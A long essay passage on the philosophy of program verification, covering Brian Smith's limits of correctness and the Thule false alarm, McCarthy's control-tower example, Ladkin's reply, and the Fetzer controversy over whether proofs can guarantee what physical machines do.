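He observed that programs normally gain acceptance by working well in use for a long time, and that a proof is at best additional insurance. He compared this with how people judge particular actions as correct or incorrect, but judge each other by how reliable they are. An army expects a soldier to obey orders, yet it may court-martial one who follows an order to murder civilians. Everyone knows that instructions are incomplete, and relies on the judgement of the person carrying them out when the instructions no longer fit the situation.

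The officers who assessed the Thule alarm used such judgement. By Smith's account, they knew that the system was new, that international tension was not especially high and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. None of this was in the warning system's model. But people also make mistakes. The design of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant left a good deal to the operators, and in the 1979 accident they did the wrong thing. Designers therefore face a dilemma, because they can specify a system more fully if they keep people out of it, but people in the system may notice what the specification omitted.

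In another example, Smith wrote that an operator had accidentally mounted a training tape, so that a warning centre briefly mistook a simulated Soviet attack for a real one. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls the story of the wrong tape a distortion. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow got into the live display, and the commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. The corrected story supports Smith's argument at least as well, because a proof about the warning program alone would not have covered the path by which test data reached the officers' screens.

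Some people would respond by building responsibility into the machine. Smith did not claim that this was impossible in principle, but he thought that nobody understood human responsibility well enough to copy it, and that AI was very far from achieving it. Even a responsible computer would sometimes be wrong, because it too would reason from partial models. He therefore suggested that negotiators look for ways to slow nuclear weapons down. His 2019 book returned to the theme. According to the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam*, it separated calculation from judgement and argued that AI was unlikely to acquire judgement.

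### Impossible, or conditional?

Smith wrote that nobody can be sure a program will do what they intend from a proof of correctness alone, which Hoare and Maurer had already granted. He also wrote that all reasoning rests on partial models and so cannot be guaranteed correct. This does not show that people can never learn anything about a computer's effects from a proof, because the things a particular model leaves out may not matter. Smith himself allowed for this when he explained the Thule alarm. He said that all models fail to match the world in indefinitely many ways, and that this one had failed in a way that was crucial and relevant.

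His argument does show that a proof about effects in the world is conditional. We can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and that meeting it will produce the effect people want if certain assumptions about the world hold. We cannot prove those assumptions mathematically. To prove that an alarm from the warning system means an attack, we would have to assume something like "only a missile returns this pattern of echoes".

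Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on software safety, thinks it matters a great deal in practice that A remains unproved. She wrote in a column that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Egdaylight quotes the column and links her view to Smith's. Her statement is an experienced specialist's judgement and not a count of accidents, but it agrees with what Hoare later said about large programs.

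### McCarthy's control tower

McCarthy gave the two kinds of claim separate names. His 1989 draft answered Fetzer and De Millo and colleagues, and does not mention Smith, but it bears directly on Smith's question. McCarthy borrowed these names from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had studied what people do by speaking. Commanding someone to leave is an illocutionary act, which depends on what the speaker says. Getting the person to leave is a perlocutionary act, which depends on the effect. In McCarthy's usage, an illocutionary specification concerns a program's inputs, outputs and internal data, while a perlocutionary specification concerns the effects of the outputs.

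His example was a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It can detect whether an aircraft has asked to land, has landed and left the runway, or is too close to the next one, and whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction. It can clear a pilot to land, or tell a pilot to slow down or follow another aircraft. Whether the program gives the right instructions for the signals it receives is a purely mathematical question, which one can settle from its text and the properties of the programming language. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely.

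A small version of the argument shows how one might get from the first claim to the second. Suppose that someone has proved that the program clears an aircraft to land only after the sensors have reported every earlier arrival off the runway. To conclude that two arriving aircraft are never on the runway together, one needs at least these assumptions, which follow McCarthy's own list closely:

1. When the sensors report that an aircraft has left the runway, it has left.
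2. Pilots land only after they receive a clearance meant for them.
3. Every aircraft that lands is using the system.

Suppose that aircraft B lands while A, an earlier arrival, is on the runway. By assumption 3, B was using the system, and by assumption 2 its pilot had a clearance. The program gave that clearance only after the sensors reported that A had left, so by assumption 1 A had left. But A might have taxied back onto the runway, so a proof assistant would reject the conclusion that A cannot be there until the author added an assumption that aircraft do not return.

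Formal proof therefore does more to expose assumptions than Smith's account of the moon suggests. If the theory covers the movements of aircraft, a gap in what it assumes about them will stop the proof. But the proof won't expose dangers from things the theory leaves out. A fuel truck parked on the runway would make the landing unsafe, but the proof would still succeed because it concerns only aircraft. Similarly, if a theory of the sky over Greenland included only missiles, aircraft and satellites, a proof could rule out false alarms from aircraft and satellites without anyone thinking of the moon. Smith was right that a proof would have given no particular reason to expect the problem.

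McCarthy concluded that safe landing can be a mathematical question only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. He regarded program verification as a branch of applied mathematics with the same philosophical problems, "real or fake", as any other branch. The logician Jon Barwise also took up this comparison that year. In *Elephant 2000*, a proposal for a programming language, McCarthy (1990) called the two kinds of specification "input-output" and "accomplishment".

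Smith had distrusted the same division, warning that designers who cannot specify what human operators will do tend to specify the system's internal actions instead. They end up proving that the system will raise the voltage on a line by three volts, although what matters is that it launches a missile only if the attack is real. McCarthy's proposal meets this objection because it requires both specifications and a proof that connects them. The value of that proof depends on its theory of the world, which proposals for provably safe AI call a world model.

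Smith used the computer scientist Terry Winograd's term "systematic domains" for the parts of the world that are easier to describe, where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance. He counted flight paths into airports among them, at least compared with conflict negotiations, so McCarthy's example was a fairly favourable one. Even there, Smith noted, people share the work with computers because the unforeseen happens. Missile warning is harder, because the other side may try to make the assumptions false. Wainstein and colleagues reported that an enemy could spoof the early warning system, black it out, attack it or go around its coverage.

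### Ladkin's reply

Smith asked whether people could sleep more easily if all these systems could be proved correct, and said no. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996), who studied accidents to computer-controlled aircraft, replied "I sure would", since a proof that a system is correct means that the system is correct. This reply takes "correct" to cover everything the system should do, whereas Smith was objecting to people who used the word to mean only that a system matches its specification. Ladkin presented the remark as a literal reading and went on to more serious objections.

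Ladkin's main objection was that Smith had confused two meanings of "model". A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the aircraft in some ways and differs in others. Ladkin called this a facsimile. A drug system needs a facsimile of the patient, and people can reasonably doubt how well it matches. But saying that a bowl holds five oranges describes the bowl itself and leaves out its other features. Similarly, if Ladkin says that his jacket is red and does not mention its buttons, his statement is still true. He drew on the philosopher Penelope Maddy, who held that people can directly perceive mathematical features such as the number of oranges. Smith had written that every act of abstraction does some violence to its subject, and Ladkin complained that he gave no argument for this.

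The distinction is a good one, and it corrects part of Smith's paper, since a description can be incomplete and still entirely true. But Smith didn't need the claim about violence to make his case, because incompleteness alone was enough to cause the Thule alarm. Even if the designers had described missile echoes with complete accuracy, their system would still have gone wrong when the moon sent back a similar echo.

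Ladkin also adapted an argument that George Berkeley made against John Locke. Locke, on a common reading, held that people perceive only the ideas that objects cause in their minds. Berkeley objected that nobody could then compare an idea with its object to see whether they were alike. Ladkin similarly argued against Smith that if designers could reach the world only through a facsimile, they could never judge whether the facsimile was any good. If they can judge it, they have some direct access to the world, and nothing in principle prevents them from describing the world directly in the specification.

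Berkeley's argument is strong against the view that people have access to the world only through models. Smith came close to that view when he wrote that the model is like a pair of glasses through which the computer looks at the world. But he also wrote that people find out how good their models are when they act, so he did not think that people were cut off from the world. He claimed that no description made in advance will include everything that may turn out to matter. Berkeley's argument does not affect that claim, because a direct description of the world can also omit the moon.

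Ladkin concluded that people can prove some systems correct, including some that perform mathematical calculations. For example, a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is required to compute a mathematical function, and people can check that it is the right function. He conceded that it may be impossible to establish exactly whether a drug dispenser or a missile early-warning system, both Smith's examples, does what its users intend. The two therefore disagreed less about nuclear warning systems than about whether the same limits apply to all computing, and on that question Ladkin had the better case.

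He also showed how to write conditions into a specification. Let P be what the system must do when its hardware works. Because hardware can fail, the specification should be "either the hardware has failed or P". If the system meets this specification and P turns out to be false, the hardware has failed, and the owner should call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers. A specification can also cover people rigorously, by stating that if the operators do their part, the system will do its part. Ladkin pointed out that parts of the crew manual for the Airbus A320 had already received a formal specification. Logic cannot establish whether a crew will follow its manual.

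Ladkin said that no similar condition protects a system against wrong requirements. One could write "either the world differs from the model or P", but this is useless because nobody could tell from it what to look for. Hardware failure works as a condition because an engineer can test for it separately. McCarthy's assumptions about sensors, pilots and stray aircraft are useful for the same reason, since an airport can inspect its sensors and watch for aircraft that are not using the system. At Thule, nobody could have watched for the moon until someone had thought to include it in the assumptions.

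## Can a mathematical proof guarantee what a physical machine does?

The equipment worked in the Thule alarm, but its designers had not accounted for the moon. The philosopher James Fetzer was concerned with the equipment itself, because a computer is a physical object and may not behave as its program requires. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in September 1988, he argued that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing by proof what programs do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

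Fetzer had trained in logic. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) notes that Fetzer won a prize at Princeton for his undergraduate thesis, and wonders what Fetzer was thinking. Paulson works on verification and was one of the critics of Fetzer's article in 1989.

### Why acceptance does not make a proof valid

Fetzer thought De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. They had predicted that verification would fail because nobody would read program proofs. He replied that whether people accept a proof is separate from whether it is valid.

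A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, a premise about the particular subject, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier lines. One such rule is to infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". The proof is valid if every line meets this condition, even if nobody has read it. According to Fetzer, mathematicians publish sketches of such proofs, and readers who accept a sketch are judging that someone could fill in the missing lines. They can be wrong, as mathematicians were when they accepted Kempe's invalid proof of the four-colour conjecture.

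This is right about validity, but De Millo and colleagues had mainly written about confidence, and a sketch that many experts have examined deserves more confidence than one that nobody has. Still, proof checkers would have removed the obstacle if it had only been a shortage of readers. Fetzer's own objection applies even to a proof that everyone correctly agrees is valid.

### What "program" can mean

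Computer scientists use the word "program" loosely. Fetzer distinguished four things that it can refer to:

1. an algorithm, such as the method of dividing by repeated subtraction;
2. an encoding of the algorithm in some notation, such as Hoare's five lines;
3. an encoding that a compiler can translate;
4. an encoding that a compiler can translate and a machine can execute.

Fetzer used "algorithm" to mean a purely logical structure and "program" to mean something a machine can run. He called programs "causal models" of algorithms because a program in a computer's memory causes physical events to occur in the pattern the algorithm specifies. Rapaport, in *Philosophy of Computer Science*, the fullest recent account of the dispute, points out that the historian Edgar Daylight draws a similar distinction between a "mathematical program" and a "computer program."

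Fetzer drew a matching distinction between abstract and physical machines. An abstract machine exists only as a set of mathematical rules, so it always does what the rules imply and cannot overheat or wear out. A physical machine is a device built to behave like the abstract one, but it may fail to.

A small memory fault shows why this matters for a proof. Suppose a computer runs Hoare's division program, and one bit of the memory holding q is stuck at 0. This is the bit that stands for 1 in binary, so that part of memory can hold only even numbers. When the program adds 1 to 0, the computer stores 0. With x = 17 and y = 5, the run goes as follows.

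| Passes completed | r | q on the abstract machine | q on the faulty computer | q·5 + r on the abstract machine | q·5 + r on the faulty computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 2 |

The faulty computer stops after three passes, as it should, but gives a quotient of 0. The invariant fails on the first pass. By Hoare's axiom for assignment, if x = r + y·(1 + q) holds before q := 1 + q, then x = r + y·q holds afterwards. In the first pass, the first equation holds before the assignment, since 12 + 5·1 is 17, but the second fails afterwards, since 12 + 5·0 is 12. So the axiom is false for this computer. The proof contains no mistake, and a proof assistant would still accept it.

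### Absolute and relative verification

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The division proof is valid, but as an argument about the faulty computer it is unsound, because one of its axioms is false for that computer. Rapaport compares a valid argument from false premises to a correct program given garbage as input.

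The difference between pure and applied mathematics works the same way. In pure arithmetic, 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the axioms, and no experiment could count against it. But if the numbers stand for litres and the plus sign means pouring together, two litres of water and two litres of alcohol make slightly less than four. Fetzer quoted Albert Einstein's remark that the laws of mathematics are certain only when they do not refer to reality.

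He therefore distinguished two kinds of verification. A theorem is absolutely verifiable if it follows from logical axioms alone, and relatively verifiable if its proof also needs empirical premises, which only observation can support. Algorithms and programs written for abstract machines can be verified absolutely, but a program that runs on a physical machine can be verified only relatively.

Some programming languages have a command, BEEP, that should make the computer sound a bell, and Rapaport uses it to explain the distinction. In Hoare's notation one could write:

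```
{The bell is in working order.} BEEP {A sound is emitted.}
```

If this rule is part of the definition of an abstract machine, it is true by definition, and a proof that uses it can be absolute. The same rule is an empirical claim when it describes a physical computer, so a proof that uses it is relative to that claim. The difficulty extends beyond bells and other outside equipment. Fetzer noted that one can replace a command to print a value with one that assigns the value to a variable, but on a physical machine an assignment changes the state of a circuit, which can also fail.

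### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, Fetzer's argument runs roughly like this:

1. A proof shows only that its conclusion follows from its premises.
2. A statement about what a running program will do describes a physical system, so a proof of it needs at least one premise about that system.
3. People can learn whether such a premise is true only from experience.
4. Experience never makes a statement about the physical world certain.
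5. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Hardly anyone would deny that a proof leads only from premises to conclusions. The claim that statements about running programs need physical premises is less secure as stated, and Ladkin thinks he can refute Fetzer in a few lines. *Scalability of Formal Methods*, a message to the system safety mailing list, explains that anyone can prove rigorously that every program satisfies the specification "P or not P", where P is any statement, and that the proof needs no premise about hardware.

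The example is correct, but only because the specification rules out no behaviour, so even a broken computer satisfies it. Fetzer's claim still holds if he limits it to statements that some behaviour of the machine could make false, which include every useful specification. He also made a narrower claim in his abstract than Ladkin's version of it, denying only that verification could be a "generally applicable and completely reliable" method.

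Conditional statements are another exception. The statement "if this computer follows the rules of the language, it will end with q = 3 and r = 2" needs no empirical premise, and it is true even of the faulty computer, which does not follow them. In 1989 J Strother Moore made a claim of this form about verified systems: "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer quoted this sentence in a public debate and remarked sarcastically that it should be welcome news to sports car manufacturers and cruise missile commanders. He had a point, because those people want to know that the system will work, and they cannot learn from the conditional whether the gates will behave as modeled. But they can learn from it that if the system departs from its specification, the gates did not behave as modeled.

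A proof about the circuits can show that an adder works if its gates do, but whether the gates work is still an empirical question. John von Neumann, whose 1945 design shaped most later computers, wrote that any device has some probability of malfunctioning, and that this probability may not be negligible in a complicated device running for a long time. He suggested that a computer might detect many of its own faults and stop, or even correct them. Rapaport, following Selmer Bringsjord, adds that the part that detects faults is also a physical device and can fail too.

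Observation alone may not settle whether a computer is working. Rapaport quotes an argument by Jeff Buechner that the same behaviour may be a breakdown if a computer is meant to compute one function and normal operation if it is meant to compute another. The faulty divider computes remainders perfectly, and counts as broken only because somebody wants the quotient as well. The premise that a device implements a given abstract machine therefore rests partly on experiment and partly on a decision about what the device is for. This strengthens Fetzer's case, since neither part comes from a proof.

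The answer depends on what "guarantee" means. Paulson's title connects the argument with the problem of induction, the question of why past experience should justify any belief about the future. If a memory cell has worked a billion times, it does not follow logically that it will work next time. If a guarantee means logical certainty, Fetzer is right that no proof provides one for a running program, and nothing else provides one for any physical object. If it means a very high probability, such as people accept when they cross a bridge, his argument gives no reason to think that verification cannot contribute to one.

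The strict standard also causes trouble for absolute verification. A person can know that a long proof is valid only by checking it with a brain or a computer, and both are physical and make mistakes. Fetzer could correctly answer that these mistakes affect what people know about the proof, not its validity. But anyone deciding whether to rely on a proof has to go by what people know, and for them the two kinds of verification differ in degree, because a relative verification has more places where an error could occur.

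### What follows for practice

Fetzer therefore warned that people who try to guarantee that programs are reliable, when no guarantee is possible, gain little and may lose a great deal, especially where a mistake would have serious consequences. According to Ladkin's summary, Fetzer also asked the American government to stop funding program verification, but the abstract of the 1988 article contains no such demand.

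This conclusion does not follow from the argument about guarantees alone. It also requires that engineers pursue verification in the false belief that it makes failure impossible, and that this belief leads them to do something harmful, such as leaving out safeguards. The first claim is doubtful, at least for specialists. In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists (1989) denied that an absolute guarantee had ever been the purpose of verification. De Millo and colleagues had offered some support for the second claim when they criticised the designers of Euclid for making no provision for run-time errors. But even if both claims were true, the obvious remedy would be to correct the belief and keep the safeguards, while still using proofs to remove the errors they can.

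How much a proof reduces risk depends on where failures come from. Suppose, with invented figures, that over a year a system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing because of a mistake in its code and a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing because of its hardware. Proving the code correct would lower the total risk about a thousandfold, though it would not guarantee that the system works. If the two figures were swapped, the proof would barely reduce the risk. Fetzer's argument holds in both cases, so it can't be used to work out which one applies to a given system.

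He also thought programmers should give up certainty and treat programs as conjectures, with each execution an attempt to refute them. He borrowed this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a general theory but never prove it. Running a program can reveal faults in the machine that no proof about the algorithm can. A single test of 17 divided by 5 would have exposed the stuck bit, but not the endless loop when y is 0, which an attempt to prove total correctness would have exposed.

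### The later restatements

By early 1990 the argument had spread to Usenet, the network of discussion groups that preceded web forums. In February, Fetzer (1990) answered Charles Martin, a persistent critic at Duke University, in *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*. Much of the message is abuse, but it also contains Fetzer's clearest short account of what he had meant. He said he had been attacking Hoare's position, not everyone who worked on verification. He wrote that he had always allowed that program verification "can exist as a branch of applied mathematics", and cited pages in the 1988 article as evidence. In his view, the questions at issue belonged to the theory of knowledge and were not technical points of verification.

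Fetzer also tried to state exactly what he and his opponents disagreed about. At a recent computer science conference, he had debated Mark Ardis and David Gries, who had both signed the ten researchers' letter. The thesis was that formal methods of program verification should be the principal methodology for assessing software reliability in every phase of development. Ardis and Gries had disowned it. If Martin rejected it too, Fetzer wrote, "perhaps we are not that far apart, after all". Martin replied that the thesis was badly worded, and that Fetzer's point was as widely known as the fact that ice melts. The two men still produced a joint technical report that year, "'The Very Idea', Indeed!"

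This position is narrower than the one in the 1988 abstract. The abstract names no opponent and reads as a verdict on program verification itself, so it is understandable that people in the field took it personally. The core claim is still that what a branch of applied mathematics says about the world depends on empirical premises, which is what Fetzer meant by relative verification.

A year later, Fetzer (1991), the best-known critic of program verification, restated his argument more formally in *Philosophical aspects of program verification*. He replied to his critics by placing the dispute within wider questions about the nature of hardware and software, and about what kinds of knowledge people can have of how they will perform. He cited an October 1989 newspaper report of a flaw in Intel's most advanced chip, an example of a physical machine that departs from its description. According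 to *Can Programs Be Verified?*, he then wrote the entry "Program Verification" for an encyclopedia of computer science and technology in 1993, and a second encyclopedia reprinted it. The 1991 article also appeared in 1993 in the anthology he edited with Colburn and Rankin.

### Fetzer's gap and Smith's

Fetzer's 1991 article, unlike his 1988 one, cites Smith's paper on the limits of correctness. People often mention Fetzer and Smith together because both deny that a proof of correctness is enough. But they worried about different steps in the same chain, as McCarthy's control tower example shows.

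The argument for safe landings combined a proof about the program's clearances with assumptions about sensors, pilots and other aircraft. Fetzer objects that it also needs the assumption that the computer in the tower follows the rules of the programming language, because the proof concerns the program as those rules define it. Smith points to a different gap, between the airport where the aircraft land and the model people used when they wrote the program and its specification.

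Either gap could close while the other stayed open. The same four cases arise for a warning system like the one at Thule:

| | The computer follows its program | The computer has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **The designers allowed for the moon** | The moon raises no alarm | A stuck bit may raise a false alarm or hide a real attack |
| **The designers forgot the moon** | The moon raises a false alarm, as in 1960 | Both kinds of error can occur |

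The designers' mistake about the sky and the faulty memory cell were separate problems, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. In arithmetic, Smith's gap between a model and the world almost disappears, but the faulty divider still gave a quotient of 0 for 17 divided by 5.

In a sense, the two gaps are of the same kind. A computer is part of the world, and the abstract machine is a simplified description of it that leaves out heat, dust and ageing. In his 1990 message, Fetzer put his problem in terms that Smith could have used when he wrote that somebody still has to establish that the abstract machines in the proofs fit the physical things they stand for. The logician Jon Barwise cited Smith when he tried to mediate in the dispute in 1989. According to Rapaport, Barwise argued that the mathematics must include reliable models of both the computer and its surroundings, including the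 people who use it.

In practice, though, the model of the chip is much easier to get right. Engineers build a chip to fit its description, test it, and discard it if it doesn't match. They can't do this with the sky or with pilots. Engineers can also compensate for chips that sometimes fail by running the same program on three computers and taking the majority answer. If each computer independently fails once in a thousand runs, at least two will fail in the same run only about three times in a million. But voting doesn't correct a program's wrong model of the world, so three computers running the same program at Thule would all have mistaken the moon for a missile attack.

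## Did anyone claim that proof gives certainty about running programs?

Fetzer's warning is useful only if somebody believed that a proof could guarantee what a running program does. In March 1989 ten computer scientists wrote in *Communications* that verification researchers had no such aim. In their letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, they accused Fetzer of attacking a "straw man" and the editors of neglecting their duty by printing his article.

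### The letter of the ten

Ten people signed the letter, including Donald Good, whose group had built Gypsy; David Gries of Cornell; and Peter Neumann and Friedrich von Henke of SRI. The others were Mark Ardis, Victor Basili, Susan Gerhart, Richard Kemmerer, David Musser and Nancy Leveson. Leveson blames unsafe requirements for nearly all software accidents, so she is unlikely to have expected too much of proofs.

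They complained that Fetzer had cited almost nothing from the verification literature and no one who had announced "conclusive absolute verification" as a goal. They listed works to start with, including an article by Good and a report by Avra Cohn of Cambridge on the VIPER microprocessor, and said that many papers carefully described the limits of proof.

They also said that some of Fetzer's statements were false, such as his claim that programs in assembly language, a notation very close to the machine's own instructions, do not lend themselves to verification. He seemed unaware, they said, that researchers had applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. The ten took him to conclude that verification was useless because it gave no certainty. By that reasoning, they said, every method of analysing a program without running it would be useless too, and so would most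 of theoretical computer science.

The rest of the letter was about the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes *Communications*. The ten argued that a professional society should educate its members about verification, including its limits, and said they would welcome an informed discussion. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and said it was dangerous because its "pretentious and ponderous style" might lead uninformed people to take it seriously.

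### Fetzer's and Denning's answers

Fetzer called the signatories "The Gang of Ten" and compared them to religious zealots, but he also answered their points. He admitted that his sentence about assembly language might be "literally false". He had been thinking of software that handles live sensor data in aircraft and missiles. Some cruise missiles, he said, could reprogram themselves on the way to the target, so someone would have to verify the new program during the flight.

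He replied that compilers, operating systems and hardware are physical things, so proofs about them can only be relative. This is consistent with his argument, but he still needed to cite the work. To show that researchers overstated what such proofs establish, he had to quote the people who had done them.

Fetzer also denied having called verification useless. He meant that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. To the charge that he had attacked a straw man, he replied that his target was Hoare's account of verification, so the charge could be true only if Hoare's own position was a straw man. He added that the phrase "conclusive absolute verification" might not appear in the literature, but that the idea did appear in the works by Hoare and Dijkstra that he had cited.

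Peter Denning, the editor in chief, defended the decision to publish. The executive editor had sent the manuscript to Rob Kling, who handled the social aspects of computing, rather than to John Rushby, who handled dependable computing, because Fetzer presented the article as mainly about verification and social processes. Kling obtained reviews from four well-known computer scientists and took Fetzer through four rounds of revision, which Denning said was more than ACM policy required. Denning did not say whether any of the reviewers worked on verification. He also announced that Rushby was organising a special section to present the field's best work to all readers, and credited Fetzer's article with prompting it.

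McCarthy disagreed with Fetzer, but in his 1989 draft he called the decision to publish Fetzer's article "a matter of editorial taste". He compared the article to an imaginary one proving that the Wright brothers' flight was only a hobby of two bicycle mechanics and that aeroplanes were basically toys. He wrote that such an article would not have advanced aviation, but the controversy would have been entertaining.

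### What Hoare wrote in 1969

Fetzer's best evidence is the opening sentence of Hoare's 1969 paper. Hoare called computer programming "an exact science" and claimed that people can, in principle, use "purely deductive reasoning" to discover from a program's text "all the consequences of executing it in any given environment".

Taken alone, this sentence sounds like the claim that Fetzer attacked. But nobody could deduce the wrong answers from the five lines of Hoare's program without also having a description of the computer's stuck memory bit. The sentence is defensible if a "given" environment means one that somebody has already described. That description has to come from examining the machine, which makes it the empirical premise that Fetzer said every such proof needs.

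Hoare attached several conditions later in the paper:

- The customer's intentions must be ones that somebody can describe rigorously.
- The language as implemented on the machine must conform to the axioms used in the proof. Hoare thought that people might prove this too, from axioms describing the "logical properties of the hardware circuits".
- Predictions from the axioms hold "except in the event of hardware failure".

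He then imagined a time when people had established the correctness of the program, the compiler and the hardware "with mathematical certainty" and could therefore predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

Both sides can cite this passage. Hoare wrote that the reliability of the electronics limits how confidently we can predict a program's results, which is much of what Fetzer argued nineteen years later. But he also wrote of establishing the correctness of hardware with mathematical certainty, which Fetzer thought impossible for any physical object. The two statements are consistent if the certainty applies to the circuit's design and the limit applies to the device built from it. Hoare probably meant this, since he spoke of the circuits' logical properties, but he did not explain the difference.

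His claims about the present were modest. He wrote that proving programs would be difficult "even for programmers of high caliber", and that it might work only for quite simple designs.

### The missing words

Many readers of the dispute saw Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment". Barwise introduced the sentence as a famous quotation but omitted those words in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 article for the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Relying on the shortened version, he concluded that the researchers who had answered Fetzer seemed to be "backing away from the position staked out by Hoare".

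Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, pointed out the omission in a letter that the *Notices* printed in February 1990. He took the environment to include the operating system, other system software and the hardware. He also objected to how Barwise and Fetzer had both quoted a 1986 article by Hoare in the magazine *Byte*. Hoare had written that "computers are mathematical machines" and that "computer programs are mathematical expressions". Neither Barwise nor Fetzer had mentioned that the next paragraph begins with "HOWEVER", in capitals. In that paragraph Hoare called these statements "general philosophical and moral principles", wrote that "all the actual evidence is against them", and added that nothing, not even programmers, was as he had described it.

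Dudley thought that Fetzer summarised Hoare fairly at the start of his 1988 article, when Fetzer wrote that Hoare wanted programming to become more like mathematics. He objected only to Fetzer treating this hope as Hoare's view of what programming already was.

Barwise admitted that he had misquoted the 1969 sentence, having copied it from Fetzer's article without checking the original. Fetzer had told him that earlier versions of the article had an ellipsis where the words were missing, but that it had somehow disappeared. The article had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision and still misquoted the main author it criticised.

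Barwise argued that restoring the words did not settle what Hoare had meant, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings in which a computer runs a program or an abstract mathematical object that represents them. On the physical reading, Barwise said, Fetzer's argument applies and nobody can prove programs correct. On the mathematical reading, people can prove programs correct, but the proofs are only as useful as the fit between the model and the real surroundings. He did not think it mattered which Hoare meant, because his own article neither attacked nor defended Hoare.

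Whether Fetzer attacked a straw man depends partly on what Hoare meant by a "given environment", and Hoare's paper contains a small clue. He uses the word "environment" again when he discusses moving a program from one computer to another. He suggests that a programmer might make the program independent of the machine with "environment enquiries", which are requests for facts about the system, such as the largest whole number it can store. Alternatively, the programmer could state an axiom about the machine as a precondition. This favours reading a given environment as one whose relevant properties people have written down as axioms. On that reading, the phrase supplies part of the condition that Fetzer accused Hoare of leaving out.

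### Could proof replace testing?

In 2025, Paulson wrote that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets people abandon testing completely. Several prominent people had written something close to that view.

*Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education* (1978), a paper among McCarthy's files, calls it "a continuing disgrace" that people still debug programs instead of proving that a program meets its specification and checking the proof by computer. It concedes that this was not yet possible for large practical programs. In 1989, McCarthy similarly said the goal was to eliminate testing a program on cases and have the user debug a proof instead. But he listed ways a verified program could still fail, including machine failure, an incorrect manual, and faults in the compiler or the proof checker. He added that programmers would be much better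 off if machine error were the usual reason for failure.

Hoare may have gone further. In *Programming Is an Engineering Profession*, Hoare (1982) urged programmers to follow closely the traditions of engineers in better established disciplines. Charles Martin, who argued with Fetzer on Usenet, reported that Hoare also said in this paper that tests are no longer needed once a program is proved. Martin called this "folly". His report is more credible because he defended verification and had no reason to help Fetzer.

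The evidence that Dijkstra made this claim is weaker. Fetzer listed Dijkstra's *A Discipline of Programming* (1976) among his references. Dijkstra's best-known remark on the subject, as quoted by Abramson and Pike (2011) in *When Formal Systems Kill*, is that testing can show the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Many people would infer that a proof can show their absence. A proof can show that the program text has no errors relative to a specification, but Dijkstra's remark is not about the machine that runs the program. Abramson and Pike also quote the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who jokingly warned readers about bugs in some code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

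### What the textbooks and the advocates said

Specialists had also published the limits of proof before Fetzer did. Martin posted two examples. The first was a 1982 textbook by Berg and colleagues, *Formal Methods of Program Verification and Specification*, which made nearly the same argument as Fetzer six years before him. It says there is no "bottom line" at which anyone can show that executing a program is guaranteed to have the desired effect. People can at best prove the program correct for some abstract machine, and whether the theorems are true, as opposed to valid, then depends on the hardware and software that implement that machine. The second was the article by Good that the ten had recommended. Good listed several reasons why a program proved in Gypsy might not behave as expected, such as an incomplete specification, a lemma assumed without proof, or a hardware malfunction. He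 concluded that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes".

Outsiders got a stronger impression of what proof could guarantee. SRI had called one of its projects a "Provably Secure Operating System", a name with none of Good's reservations. Barwise reports that John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom *Communications* invited to put the dispute in perspective, concluded that proponents had oversold verification. Paulson notes that Cohn herself criticised misleading claims about what people had verified. The claims made for VIPER became a well-known example of this.

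Fetzer was inconsistent about whom he was accusing. In 1989, three researchers summarised his argument, giving as its first premise that the purpose of verification is to guarantee a program's performance. According to Barwise, Fetzer accepted the summary if the premise described what proponents of verification endorsed, "implicitly or explicitly". A year later, Fetzer told Martin that he had been attacking Hoare's position, not the community.

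The next day, Fetzer (1990) set out eight theses in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* to separate the possible positions. Three concern what counts as a verification, and the other five concern what proofs can show and how people should use them. Martin agreed with Fetzer on all five. Ralph Johnson, of the University of Illinois, rejected all of them.

| Thesis | Fetzer | Martin | Johnson |
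|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs can give an absolute guarantee of a program's performance | False | False | Rejects |
| Proofs can give only relative, inconclusive evidence of performance | True | True | Rejects |
| Proofs should be the only method of assessing reliability | False | False | Rejects |
| Proofs should be the main method of assessing reliability | False | False | Rejects |
| Proofs should be one method among several | True | True | Rejects |

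Johnson objected to the wording more than to the substance. He wrote that nothing gives an absolute guarantee, and that testing certainly doesn't. But he thought "inconclusive" suggests that people learn nothing definite from a proof, when they can conclude that the program has no "dumb coding errors". He rejected the last three theses because a proof makes software more reliable without measuring how reliable it is.

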